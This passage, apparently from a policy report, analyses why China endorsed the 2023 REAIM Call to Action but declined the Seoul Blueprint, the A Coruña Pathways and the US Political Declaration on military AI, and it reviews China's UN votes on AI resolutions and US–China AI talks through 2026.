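The disclosure undertaking is a more plausible reason, because it would have demanded more of China than of the United States. The Pentagon had already published its directive on autonomous weapons, its ethics principles and several strategies, so it had plenty of "appropriate information" to release. China publishes little about how it reviews or tests weapons, and even a short report would have invited questions about what was missing. But Chinese officials have defended secrecy mainly in connection with nuclear forces, and have not publicly raised this undertaking as a problem. China could also have technically complied by publishing a page of general statements, since each state decides what is appropriate.

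Analysts have also suggested that China objects to the declaration's substance. In the South China Morning Post report *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, Wang writes that observers saw China as more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. The declaration hardly limits anyone's options, so this explanation is more convincing as a worry about future measures than as an objection to the current text. Endorsers agreed to refine the measures and add new ones, and China may have expected that a group made up largely of US partners would eventually add something it disliked. China could have rejected the addition, but by then it would already have given the process its support.

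China could also object that the declaration asks too little. The revised text includes neither China's rule that weapons must remain under human control nor its principle against seeking "absolute military advantage". The US government, which issued the declaration, also opposes the kind of binding treaty on autonomous weapons that China conditionally supports. But endorsers promise to promote the measures "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, so China could have endorsed the declaration and still argued for a treaty in Geneva. In Lima, China also affirmed a sentence on military AI that is much vaguer than any of the declaration's ten measures.

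Since 2025 China has had even less reason to reconsider, because the working groups where a new endorser could have tried to change the text are no longer active. China would now be adopting an American document without gaining a regular meeting at which to amend it.

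## Why did China back the first REAIM summit text and not the next two?

At the Hague summit where the United States presented its Political Declaration, China endorsed a separate text, the REAIM Call to Action. Governments agreed it on 16 February 2023, and the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list of 57 supporters that includes both China and the United States. The list shows that a 2026 Reuters story from A Coruña, carried by ThePrint, is wrong to say China stayed out in 2023 as well as 2024. Two earlier Reuters reports are right about 2023. One was written from The Hague, and the other, Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, was written from Seoul on the day China declined the second text.

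China endorsed the first REAIM text and declined the next two, so a good explanation has to fit all three summits.

### Who ran the summits

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit and South Korea co-hosted it, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). South Korea hosted the second, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026, with the Netherlands and South Korea.

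The United States has not hosted any of the REAIM summits. It endorsed the first two texts but led neither, so "US-led" is accurate for the Political Declaration but not for REAIM. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, describes the series as an initiative by middle powers, meaning countries with diplomatic weight that are not great powers. Lee reports that the co-hosts in Seoul aimed to stop any single country from dominating the discussion.

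American allies have nevertheless been prominent in REAIM. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain belong to NATO, and South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably regard REAIM as a project of America's friends, but American allies were already prominent at the first summit in The Hague, where China backed the text.

### From shared understanding to procedures

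The REAIM (2023) text from The Hague has 25 points and requires very little of its supporters. In most of the first 16, they "recognise", "note" or "see a need" for something. The rest mainly invite governments, companies and researchers to study military AI, share good practice and develop national principles. Governments say they will work to ensure that humans remain responsible for decisions, but the word "weapon" does not appear. According to Reuters, human rights experts complained at the time that the text left out AI-guided drones and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict.

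It also contains points China would have liked. One warns against "premature adoption" of military AI without enough testing, which is close to a phrase in China's 2021 paper. Another says developing countries in particular should benefit from international exchange.

The Seoul Blueprint has fewer points but covers more sensitive subjects. It calls for particular attention to AI-enabled weapons, software that supports combat decisions, and AI in cyber, electronic and information operations. It also calls for human judgement and control over the use of force, and it contains the nuclear clause. The A Coruña text, Pathways to Action, drops the nuclear clause and concentrates on procedures. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) quotes the summit's aim of turning agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures".

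| | Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 25 points, mostly acknowledgements and invitations | 20 points on security, responsible use and future governance | 28 points, mostly recommended practices |
| New subjects | First text in the series | Weapons and the use of force, nuclear decisions, proliferation, "irresponsible actors" | Audit trails, incident reports, visits between facilities, crisis communication, artificial general intelligence |
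| Nuclear clause | No | Yes | No |
| Mentions the US Political Declaration | No | Yes | No |
| Endorsers | 57 on the Dutch list | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 on a later list |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Suppose an armed drone destroys a bus because its software misclassified the bus as a military truck. Under the Call to Action, the army should accept that people are responsible for the strike. Under the Blueprint, its staff should also be able to explain and trace the software's output. Under the Pathways, the army should already have kept records throughout the system's life and have a way to report the incident. It should also consider digital forensics and clear procedures for an investigation. The government could then share what it learned with other countries, although this is voluntary and subject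 to national security.

### China's conduct in Seoul

China sent a government delegation to Seoul and took part in a ministerial dialogue there, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that Ma urged the major powers in particular to be prudent, respect other countries' security concerns and avoid an arms race. He also encouraged countries to strengthen risk assessment, train personnel and manage AI systems by grade. Much of this would have fitted into the Blueprint.

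The next day a Chinese broadcaster asked China's foreign ministry about the summit. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, began her answer with Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). She listed five principles that the delegation had presented: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance, and multilateralism. She said the principles were well recognised by other parties and that China would "remain open and constructive".

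Mao did not mention the Blueprint or say why China had not endorsed it, and nobody in the published transcript asked her. Fox News (2024) writes that she gave no reason when "pressed for details", which suggests tougher questioning than the ministry's transcript shows. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately reply to a request for comment. That headline overstates what China refused, since the Blueprint does not ban anything.

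Global Times also gave no reason for China's absence from the endorsers, but complained that foreign media had "hyped" it. The complaint suggests that China did not want its refusal to look like a rejection of the summit, and other Chinese behaviour in Seoul supports this. CISS, the research centre at Tsinghua University, brought Chinese experts at South Korea's invitation and ran its own session on risks and trust in military AI (CISS, 2024). The session's speakers came from Chinese and American universities, the AI company Anthropic and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The Chinese experts do not speak for the government, but a delegation that wanted to boycott the process would probably not have arrived with them.

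### More concrete commitments

The people closest to the drafting stressed that the second text went further than the first. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Lee that the first summit had been about shared understanding and "now we are getting more towards action". Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR called the Blueprint an incremental step, but warned that "going too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. Neither was speaking specifically about China, but their remarks fit its choices, and roughly 30 of the governments that came to Seoul in September 2024 also did not back the Blueprint.

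The two texts differed little in what they required of states, however. Brekelmans said that the Blueprint laid out what kind of risk assessments countries should make, but the Blueprint never specifies what an assessment should contain. On testing and oversight, it commits states to "engaging in further discussions". Just Security calls the document "light on how to operationalize" its 20 actions. Ma himself had just recommended risk assessment and training, so China is unlikely to have rejected the Blueprint over those.

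China may instead have worried about where the process was heading. In Seoul, states promised further discussions on "international normative frameworks", testing protocols and accountability. Endorsing the Blueprint would have made it harder for China to object when the hosts proposed detailed procedures at the next summit, which they did. This resembles the concern that the Political Declaration's endorsers might add measures China disliked. Such a worry would explain why China accepted a modest text in 2023 and refused a slightly more ambitious one in 2024, but China has not confirmed that this was its motive.

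### The nuclear clause

Just Security states that the nuclear language was China's main reason for objecting to the Blueprint. GZERO Media (2024) also linked the refusal to earlier White House remarks that China would not commit to keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. The timing fits this explanation, since the nuclear clause was new in Seoul and China had not yet publicly affirmed the principle.

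But Mao and Ma did not mention the clause, and China affirmed human control of nuclear decisions in Lima two months later. If the clause was the obstacle, China probably objected to its breadth, since it also covers actions that inform a nuclear decision and carry it out.

China may also have withheld its endorsement in Seoul as a tactic, because it was still negotiating the Lima sentence with the United States. By Sullivan's account, those talks took more than a year, so they were under way when the Seoul summit met. Endorsing the broader Seoul clause would have given the United States more than it later obtained in Lima, and China would have had neither a meeting of presidents nor any credit for agreeing. Nobody involved has said that China made this calculation.

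The clause did not have the same effect on all the other nuclear-armed states. India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but, like China, did not endorse the Blueprint. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan did. The first three had written the clause's wording, so their support is weak evidence that other states could accept it. Pakistan's support is stronger evidence, because Pakistan is a partner of China and outside any Western alliance. A country could therefore accept the clause without being close to NATO, although Pakistan, unlike China, does not have to hide a growing arsenal from the United States.

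### Hosts, Russia and a Chinese alternative

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News that China is "always wary" of international agreements that it did not help to design, and sees these efforts as attempts to limit its use of AI for military advantage. The word "always" is too strong, because China endorsed the text of the Hague summit, which it did not host.

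The hosts also became less Western between The Hague and Seoul. The founders were the Netherlands, a NATO member, and South Korea, a US ally. Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom joined them as hosts in Seoul. If China objected mainly to allied hosts, it should have found Seoul at least as acceptable as The Hague. But China might still have cared more about who wrote the text once it had enough substance that it could affect China.

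Russia's exclusion is an even weaker explanation. DW notes that the organisers did not invite Russia to Seoul, but Reuters reports that they did not invite it to The Hague either, and China backed the text there. China might have stayed out in Seoul to support a close partner or to protest against a closed guest list, but both reasons would also have applied at The Hague. Ukraine missed the first summit and endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, but there is no sign that this influenced China.

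China also had an alternative to promote by the time of the Seoul summit. Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative eleven months earlier, after China endorsed the Call to Action, and the UN General Assembly had since adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that China reminded the ministerial roundtable about the initiative, and suggests that Beijing may feel it already plays a larger part in writing global norms. China's own statements support this explanation better than the others, because Mao also began with the initiative. But the initiative is mainly about civilian AI and hardly replaces a document like the Blueprint, so China could have promoted both.

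The Blueprint also acknowledges the US Political Declaration by name, which would have given China further cause for reluctance. The declaration appears in a list with the Geneva talks and other UN work, so endorsing the Blueprint would not have meant endorsing the declaration, but China would have recognised the Blueprint as part of the same effort.

The Blueprint also calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, but does not define those actors. The United States defends its chip controls as a way to limit China's military AI, and could have cited this passage to support them. The passage also says such measures should not undermine fair access to AI for non-military uses, which partly addresses China's complaint. China does not seem to have raised these concerns in public, so they are only possible objections.

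### A Coruña without either power

The third summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 (about 41 per cent) endorsed the Pathways to Action on the day, compared with about 64 per cent in Seoul. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and the undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. Neither China nor the United States is on that list. According to RSIS, this was the first REAIM outcome document that neither country supported.

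Support also fell among governments other than China and the United States. Of the 57 supporters on the Dutch list from 2023, 24 are missing from the Spanish one, including seven NATO members besides the United States: Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Eight Arab governments supported the Call to Action, but only Morocco is on the Spanish list. Some of the missing governments may not have attended, and others could still join.

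Several delegates told Reuters, in the story ThePrint carried, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The absence of Poland and the Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, would fit this account, although Reuters does not name the hesitant countries. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even though the document was not binding.

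Brekelmans said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side is tempted to stay unrestricted whatever the other does, although they would be better off if both accepted limits. He cited the speed of Russian and Chinese development as a reason both to move faster on AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

The story gives no official American reason for staying out. But the Trump administration had voted against UN resolutions on military AI two months earlier, so the refusal was probably part of a wider change in American policy and not only a reaction to a longer text.

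### The Chinese case against the 2026 text

China sent Li Chijiang, another deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. The ministry's readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, repeats the principles China had presented in Seoul. Li called for human control of relevant weapon systems and an end to the pursuit of absolute military advantage, and asked for the UN to play "its due role". He also said China would continue "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, while avoiding an arms race and keeping its policies transparent. The readout does not explain why China declined to endorse the text.

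Geopolitechs also summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a writer for Beijing Daily, a newspaper run by the Communist Party's Beijing committee. Jin mainly argues that the declaration had no way to offset the advantages of countries that developed military AI early, so its rules could entrench Western dominance and restrict the countries trying to catch up. Jin adds that principles such as "responsible use" were vague, that some provisions might contain ideological bias, and that China needs room to develop and deploy its own systems. This is the fullest Chinese account of the decision, but it is a journalist's analysis and the foreign ministry has not adopted it.

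Testing best illustrates the fear of entrenching early leaders. The REAIM text from A Coruña calls for states to test military AI thoroughly, certify it where appropriate and link each system to the uses for which they have tested it. An army with long-established test ranges and evaluation staff could do this with modest effort, but one still building them might have to delay new systems and would probably be judged by methods its rivals had developed.

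This is a burden for many countries, but the text is not designed to freeze the current ranking. It does not limit what an army may build. It calls for testing in proportion to a system's benefits and risks, and for technology cooperation that recognises "existing asymmetries" between countries. China also has the means to test software. The argument is more convincing as an objection that nothing limits the leading country, since China has repeatedly asked states to renounce absolute military advantage and the Pathways contain no such principle.

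Jin's account also presents the declaration as too vague and weak to be worth signing, yet restrictive enough to threaten China's development. Both criticisms can be true only if the vagueness is the danger, because influential countries could later decide what "responsible" means and accuse others of failing to meet that standard. In its white paper, China expresses a similar fear about rules made by blocs.

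The same analysis fits American behaviour less well. Jin argues that the United States prefers to write rules within its own alliances and exclude countries such as China. Yet the United States refused the Spanish text, even though 24 of the 45 governments on the list belong to NATO and four others, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, are also American allies.

### The missing nuclear clause

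The Pathways omit the Seoul text's clause on nuclear weapons, although an expert commission set up by the Hague summit recommended something stronger, a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorise nuclear use. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains why a binding agreement was rejected better than it explains why the Seoul clause was dropped, since Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States had all accepted that clause.

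China did not endorse the A Coruña text even though it left out the nuclear clause. This counts against the idea that the clause was China's only objection to the REAIM texts. Even if the clause was decisive in Seoul, China's decision in A Coruña needs another explanation. India and Israel are not on the Spanish list of endorsing countries either.

The evidence is not clear-cut, because the Pathways build on the Blueprint. They call for the principles of both earlier documents to be put into practice, and ask states to make their defence industries aware of those principles. By endorsing the Pathways, China would have helped to promote the Blueprint, which it had declined, including its nuclear clause. China may have objected to that, but the more demanding procedures are a simpler explanation. The Pathways ask for audit trails, incident reports and information about how states review their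 weapons, all of which are difficult for a country that publishes little about its armed forces.

The qualifications in the text weaken this explanation somewhat, because states would share only "appropriate information", and only when consistent with national security. China could have complied with a few general statements, much as it could have under the Political Declaration. It was also willing to discuss such measures. CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that Xiao, the centre's deputy director, spoke on the summit's confidence-building panel and described the centre's unofficial dialogue with American experts. But talking about transparency at a conference commits a government to less than endorsing a list of practices does.

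### American support and China's choices

American support for a REAIM text does not by itself explain whether China endorsed it. At the first summit, China endorsed the Call to Action alongside the United States, even though Washington was launching its own declaration there. In A Coruña, China declined to endorse the text even though the United States had also withheld its support and the text no longer mentioned the American declaration.

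American support for the Blueprint may still have contributed to China's refusal in Seoul. Relations over chips and arms control had deteriorated since The Hague, and the Blueprint was harder for China to join because it recognised the US declaration and touched on nuclear command. We cannot tell from A Coruña whether China would have accepted the Blueprint without American support, because the text became more demanding at the same time as the United States withdrew. China may also have decided before it knew what the Americans would do.

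The American refusal could have given China a new reason to stay out. If China had endorsed the Pathways without the United States, it would have accepted political commitments on testing, records and disclosure that its main military rival had declined. Under the Call to Action, both countries had accepted the same commitments, as they would have under the Blueprint if China had endorsed it. No Chinese statement on A Coruña gives this reason, but Brekelmans and Jin both described the same problem of one-sided restraint.

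## What do China's votes at the United Nations show?

China says the UN should be the main place to discuss military AI, so its votes there show how it treats such texts in a forum it accepts. Since March 2024 the General Assembly has adopted several resolutions on AI, some drafted by the United States or China and others by states without nuclear weapons. The last row of the table is a nuclear disarmament resolution that does not concern AI, but China's reasons for opposing it help readers interpret its other votes.

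| Resolution | Main sponsors | Result in the Assembly (yes–no–abstain) | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | Consensus | Co-sponsored | Drafted | Did not block |
| AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Consensus | Drafted | Co-sponsored | Did not block |
| Military AI (80/58), December 2025 | Netherlands, South Korea | 167–5–5 | Yes, very probably | No | No |
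| Autonomous weapons (80/57), December 2025 | Austria | 164–6–7 | Abstained | No | No |
| AI in NC3 (80/23), December 2025 | Mexico | 118–9–44 | Abstained, very probably | No | No |
| Roadmap to a world without nuclear weapons, December 2025 | Japan | 147–5–26 | No | Abstained in committee | No |

### How a vote works

The same 193 states vote in the First Committee in the autumn and in the full Assembly in December. If no delegation asks for a vote, the chair declares the draft adopted and every state is part of the consensus. In 2025 the committee adopted 14 of its 63 texts this way, according to the United Nations. It held recorded votes on the other 49, with each country's choice displayed in the room. Abstentions do not count towards the majority, so they cannot block a resolution.

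The chair told delegates in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that each delegation had five minutes to explain its votes, before or after the committee acted. The chair also said the rules barred sponsors from explaining votes on their own drafts.

An abstention withholds support without opposing the text, and the reasons vary widely. Two explanations of votes on the NC3 resolution, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), illustrate this. India abstained but said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It considered the subject too complex and some concepts too unclear, and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Japan valued Mexico's work on the text but wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Neither objected to human control, so China's abstention on the same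 text is not evidence that it had changed its mind since Lima.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that the United States, Russia, Iran, Israel, Britain and France each requested votes on one or more of the three AI texts in 2025. China requested none, although it did request votes on Japan's nuclear text. It may have been content to let the AI texts pass by consensus, or it may have known that others would force a vote anyway.

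### The civilian resolutions of 2024

The United States drafted and China co-sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which concerns the use of safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 21 March 2024, as 王 reports in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (2026), a China News Service story. That July the Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with the United States as a co-sponsor. Later, in Lima, both governments cited their support for each other's resolutions.

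China's support for the American text counts against the view that China avoids texts because the United States wrote them. China could have let the draft pass without adding its name, but it became a co-sponsor, eight months before Lima and six months before it declined the Blueprint in Seoul.

But the resolution is weak evidence of what China would accept on military AI. It covers only civilian uses, and its emphasis on development suits China's own diplomacy. Co-sponsoring it was also politically easier for China than endorsing the Political Declaration would have been, because an adopted resolution belongs to the UN as a whole, whereas states that endorsed the Political Declaration joined a group in which the United States had a leading role. China may also have expected American support for its own resolution in return, although neither government has described the exchange as a bargain.

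Agreement on civilian AI did not last. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a text on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. Russia had proposed the text, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

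### The Dutch and South Korean resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, also brought military AI to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted their first resolution, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, and the United States voted for it. The resolution led the UN to ask governments for their views, and China submitted its reply in April 2025.

The second resolution, 80/58, also mainly arranges for states to exchange views. It provides for informal talks in Geneva on the secretary-general's report, including the opportunities and challenges of military AI, existing and new proposals for norms, and next steps. It does not set rules for how armed forces must test an AI system or when a person must approve an attack.

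The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against the resolution. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China very likely voted yes, because it is in neither group and its delegation was present, having abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution at the same meeting.

China also seems to have had no reservations it wanted to put on record. Reaching Critical Will lists seven countries that explained their votes on the text in committee, and China is not one of them. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador spoke at the Geneva talks that the resolution set up.

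Opponents and sceptics had forced separate votes on 14 paragraphs in committee, but none drew more than four votes against. For the committee's vote on the whole text, Reaching Critical Will reports 163 in favour and the Arms Control Association reports 166. Both report five against and five abstaining.

The United States switched its vote from yes to no under a new president. In its *Explanation of vote*, it said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution risked leading to centralised control over AI and American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI and welcomed discussions outside the UN with other countries.

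This argument is about what the resolution might lead to, since an informal exchange of views cannot control anything. China has shown a similar fear that rules made by blocs outside the UN could later be used to justify sanctions. The American preference for other forums is also an incomplete explanation, because two months later the United States declined to endorse the REAIM text in A Coruña, which was not a UN text.

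China therefore very probably supported a military AI text from the founders of REAIM a year after declining the Blueprint in Seoul. The UN setting may explain the change, but the resolution was also less demanding than the Blueprint and had no nuclear clause.

### Abstaining on autonomous weapons

In resolution 80/57, the General Assembly called on members of the CCW, the weapons convention whose Geneva talks China prefers, to work towards completing the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to future negotiations. It also encouraged states to hold further discussions that take account of legal, technological, ethical, humanitarian and security concerns.

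China abstained, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea voted against. The resolution supported work in the CCW, China's preferred forum, so China can hardly have abstained because the Assembly was ignoring the CCW.

Reaching Critical Will records that China explained its vote but does not give the content. China's papers on autonomous weapons suggest two likely reasons. China wants states to agree first on which weapons they are discussing, and to negotiate a treaty only "when the conditions are mature". A call to complete the elements of an instrument sets a faster pace than that. Encouraging further exchanges could also give other forums a larger role at the expense of the CCW, where China can block an agreement.

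Both reasons are inferences, but they explain an abstention better than a no vote. China says it supports an eventual treaty, so it would have had trouble explaining a vote against a resolution that points towards one. The United States could vote no without contradicting itself because it opposes binding rules.

### The nuclear resolution

China's abstention on the NC3 resolution is harder to reconcile with its support for the UN. The resolution's first sponsors were Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN General Assembly. None of the six has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO, so this was not a text by the United States and its allies. It dealt with only one military use of AI, and its preamble cited China's affirmation in Lima.

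Mexico had also kept the demands modest. When it introduced the draft on 30 October 2025, it said that consultations had begun in July and that the text had no budgetary implications and proposed no new mechanism or process. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition. It complained that the nuclear-weapon states had "elected to turn their back" despite Mexico's attempts to find common ground.

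Mennesson and Harjani's account implies that China abstained, but the United Nations names only the nine states that opposed the resolution. Six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states that did not vote against the resolution. China was thus among the least hostile of the nuclear-armed states, although it looks reluctant compared with the 118 states that supported the resolution.

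#### What the other nuclear powers said

Russia raised the most detailed objections recorded in the United Nations transcript of the committee's 30 October meeting. It argued that states should not treat AI in nuclear forces separately from the wider balance between nuclear powers, and that states with nuclear weapons should lead such discussions because the subject is sensitive. It also called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Without agreed definitions, it said, any commitment would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations. Russia urged other delegations to join it in voting no.

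The argument about definitions has some merit, but it would apply equally to the Lima sentence, which China accepted. Vague wording alone therefore did not stop China from affirming the principle.

France delivered a joint explanation of their votes for itself, Britain and the United States. The three probably did not object to human control itself, since all of them had promised it in 2022 in broader terms than the Lima statement. Their votes show that a nuclear power can support human control, even in broad terms, and still oppose a UN resolution on it.

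Australia, which supported the resolution, treated the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States as a reason for nuclear powers to accept the text. It told the committee that it appreciated the support for those commitments, and encouraged Mexico to keep working with the nuclear-weapon states. Like Japan, it also wanted more attention to the opportunities of AI.

#### China's likely reasons

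Reaching Critical Will reports that China explained its vote on the NC3 text, but does not report what China said. The best available guide to China's thinking is its explanation of a different vote. On 30 October, China told the committee that it would oppose Japan's resolution on a roadmap to a world without nuclear weapons because the text was unbalanced and "heavily politicized", and because Japan had not adopted China's proposed amendments.

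One of China's complaints was that some countries were trying to turn their nuclear transparency measures into uniform standards. It asked for voluntary measures instead, as its white paper did the following month, and announced that it would vote against two paragraphs for this reason. One of them passed in the committee by 130 votes to 2, with 24 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). If China voted as it had announced, only one other state opposed that paragraph.

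The NC3 resolution raises a similar issue. In it, the UN General Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control of NC3 systems. Publishing such a policy would lead to questions that the Lima sentence does not raise.

Mexico's text also includes concessions that China would have welcomed, such as voluntary reporting. It contains no request that China reduce its arsenal or stop producing fissile material, and it does not mention China's nuclear build-up. These differences may explain why China voted against Japan's text but apparently only abstained on Mexico's.

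China also had reason not to vote no. The text cited its affirmation with the United States, so voting against it would have raised questions about whether China still stood by what Xi had said in Lima. The United States did vote against the text, but Biden was no longer in office in 2025, while Xi was.

US criticism in the committee may have added to China's caution about disclosure. On 3 November the United States accused China of building up its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely", according to the United Nations. Any NC3 policy that China published would have given its critics more to examine. The accusation came after the committee voted on the text, so it cannot have caused China's vote, but US officials had made similar complaints for years.

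China may also agree with Russia that nuclear-armed states should handle this subject among themselves, which would explain why it affirmed human control with the United States in Lima but abstained when countries without nuclear weapons led the drafting. But China has not proposed moving the subject to talks among the nuclear powers, and the US Department of Defense says China has shown no willingness to advance such talks on nuclear risk reduction. China's own statements better support concern about disclosure as the reason.

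Whatever China's main reason, the vote shows that its preference for the UN has limits. Every member state could take part, the sponsors were not American allies in NATO, and the text created no new body, but China still withheld its support from a principle close to the one it had accepted in Lima.

China also voted differently from Russia in December 2025, when Russia voted against all three AI texts and China opposed none of them. Sullivan had said that China hesitated before Lima, a year earlier, partly because a deal would reveal a difference with Russia.

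### Returning to the same subjects in 2026

In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly put AI in NC3 on the agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026. Even this commitment to discuss the subject again divided states. In one of the separate votes in 2025, the Assembly adopted the paragraph containing it by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

Autonomous weapons also returned to the agenda. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, an undated page by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, probably refers to the First Committee's vote in autumn 2026, since the 2025 resolution received 156 votes in favour in committee and 164 in the Assembly. If so, support in committee grew by seven votes in a year. The total does not show whether China was one of the new supporters.

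The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the result, according to an Associated Press story in Arab News. The target date could make it harder for China to keep its support for a treaty conditional, because China would have to say whether it considers the conditions mature.

China had more success with its own resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, the text it has used to criticise export controls. By 4 December 2026 the Assembly had again adopted it by a large majority, as CGTN reports in *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that building barriers in science and technology goes against the will of the people. China presents this majority as evidence of what the world wants on access to technology, but it did not join the majority that had called for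 human control over nuclear command systems a year earlier.

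## Has the US–China channel gone beyond nuclear weapons since?

Trump and Xi do not appear to have reaffirmed the Lima statement together. In November 2025, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that they extend it to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it. Six months later, shortly before Trump visited Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still described reaffirming the statement as something the two presidents "could" do.

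Each government has treated the principle differently in its own statements. The Trump administration promised the 2026 NPT review conference that it would keep a human in the loop, but that commits only the United States. China left the Lima sentence out of both its 2025 papers on military AI but has not withdrawn it. The Lima statement still stands, mainly because neither side has disowned it.

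The two governments have begun to discuss AI more generally. According to one American account, they agreed in November 2026 on a rule that covers much more than nuclear weapons.

### AI talks run by trade negotiators

When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they set up two tracks for regular talks between senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the economic track. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, leads the political track with Wang Yi.

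The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a few days later Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said they had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. Guo talked about developing and governing AI for the common good and did not mention weapons.

Trump said that he and Xi had also discussed a nuclear arms pact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying U.S.-China ties* (2026). Little beyond Trump's word supports this, and Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that diplomatic sources could not confirm the delivery of a written proposal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that the two presidents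 agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms control experts use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side gains by striking first, but here the phrase describes the relationship as a whole.

The AI dialogue took months to arrange. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides would meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington that month. These would be their first AI talks under Trump, so the second round that Sullivan and Wang agreed to in August 2024 had not taken place under the new administration. The two sides planned to discuss the risks of increasingly powerful AI models and the tensions created by competition over them.

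According to a Fudan University analysis, which also cites Reuters, the two countries' trade teams had become the main coordinators on AI because they already met often, and the dialogue was likely to lean towards trade issues such as export controls. That focus would have suited China, which had tried to discuss the controls in Geneva in 2024. The trade teams' role helps explain why a Treasury secretary later became the main source for a promise about armed forces.

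### Matching texts in September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges at the consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

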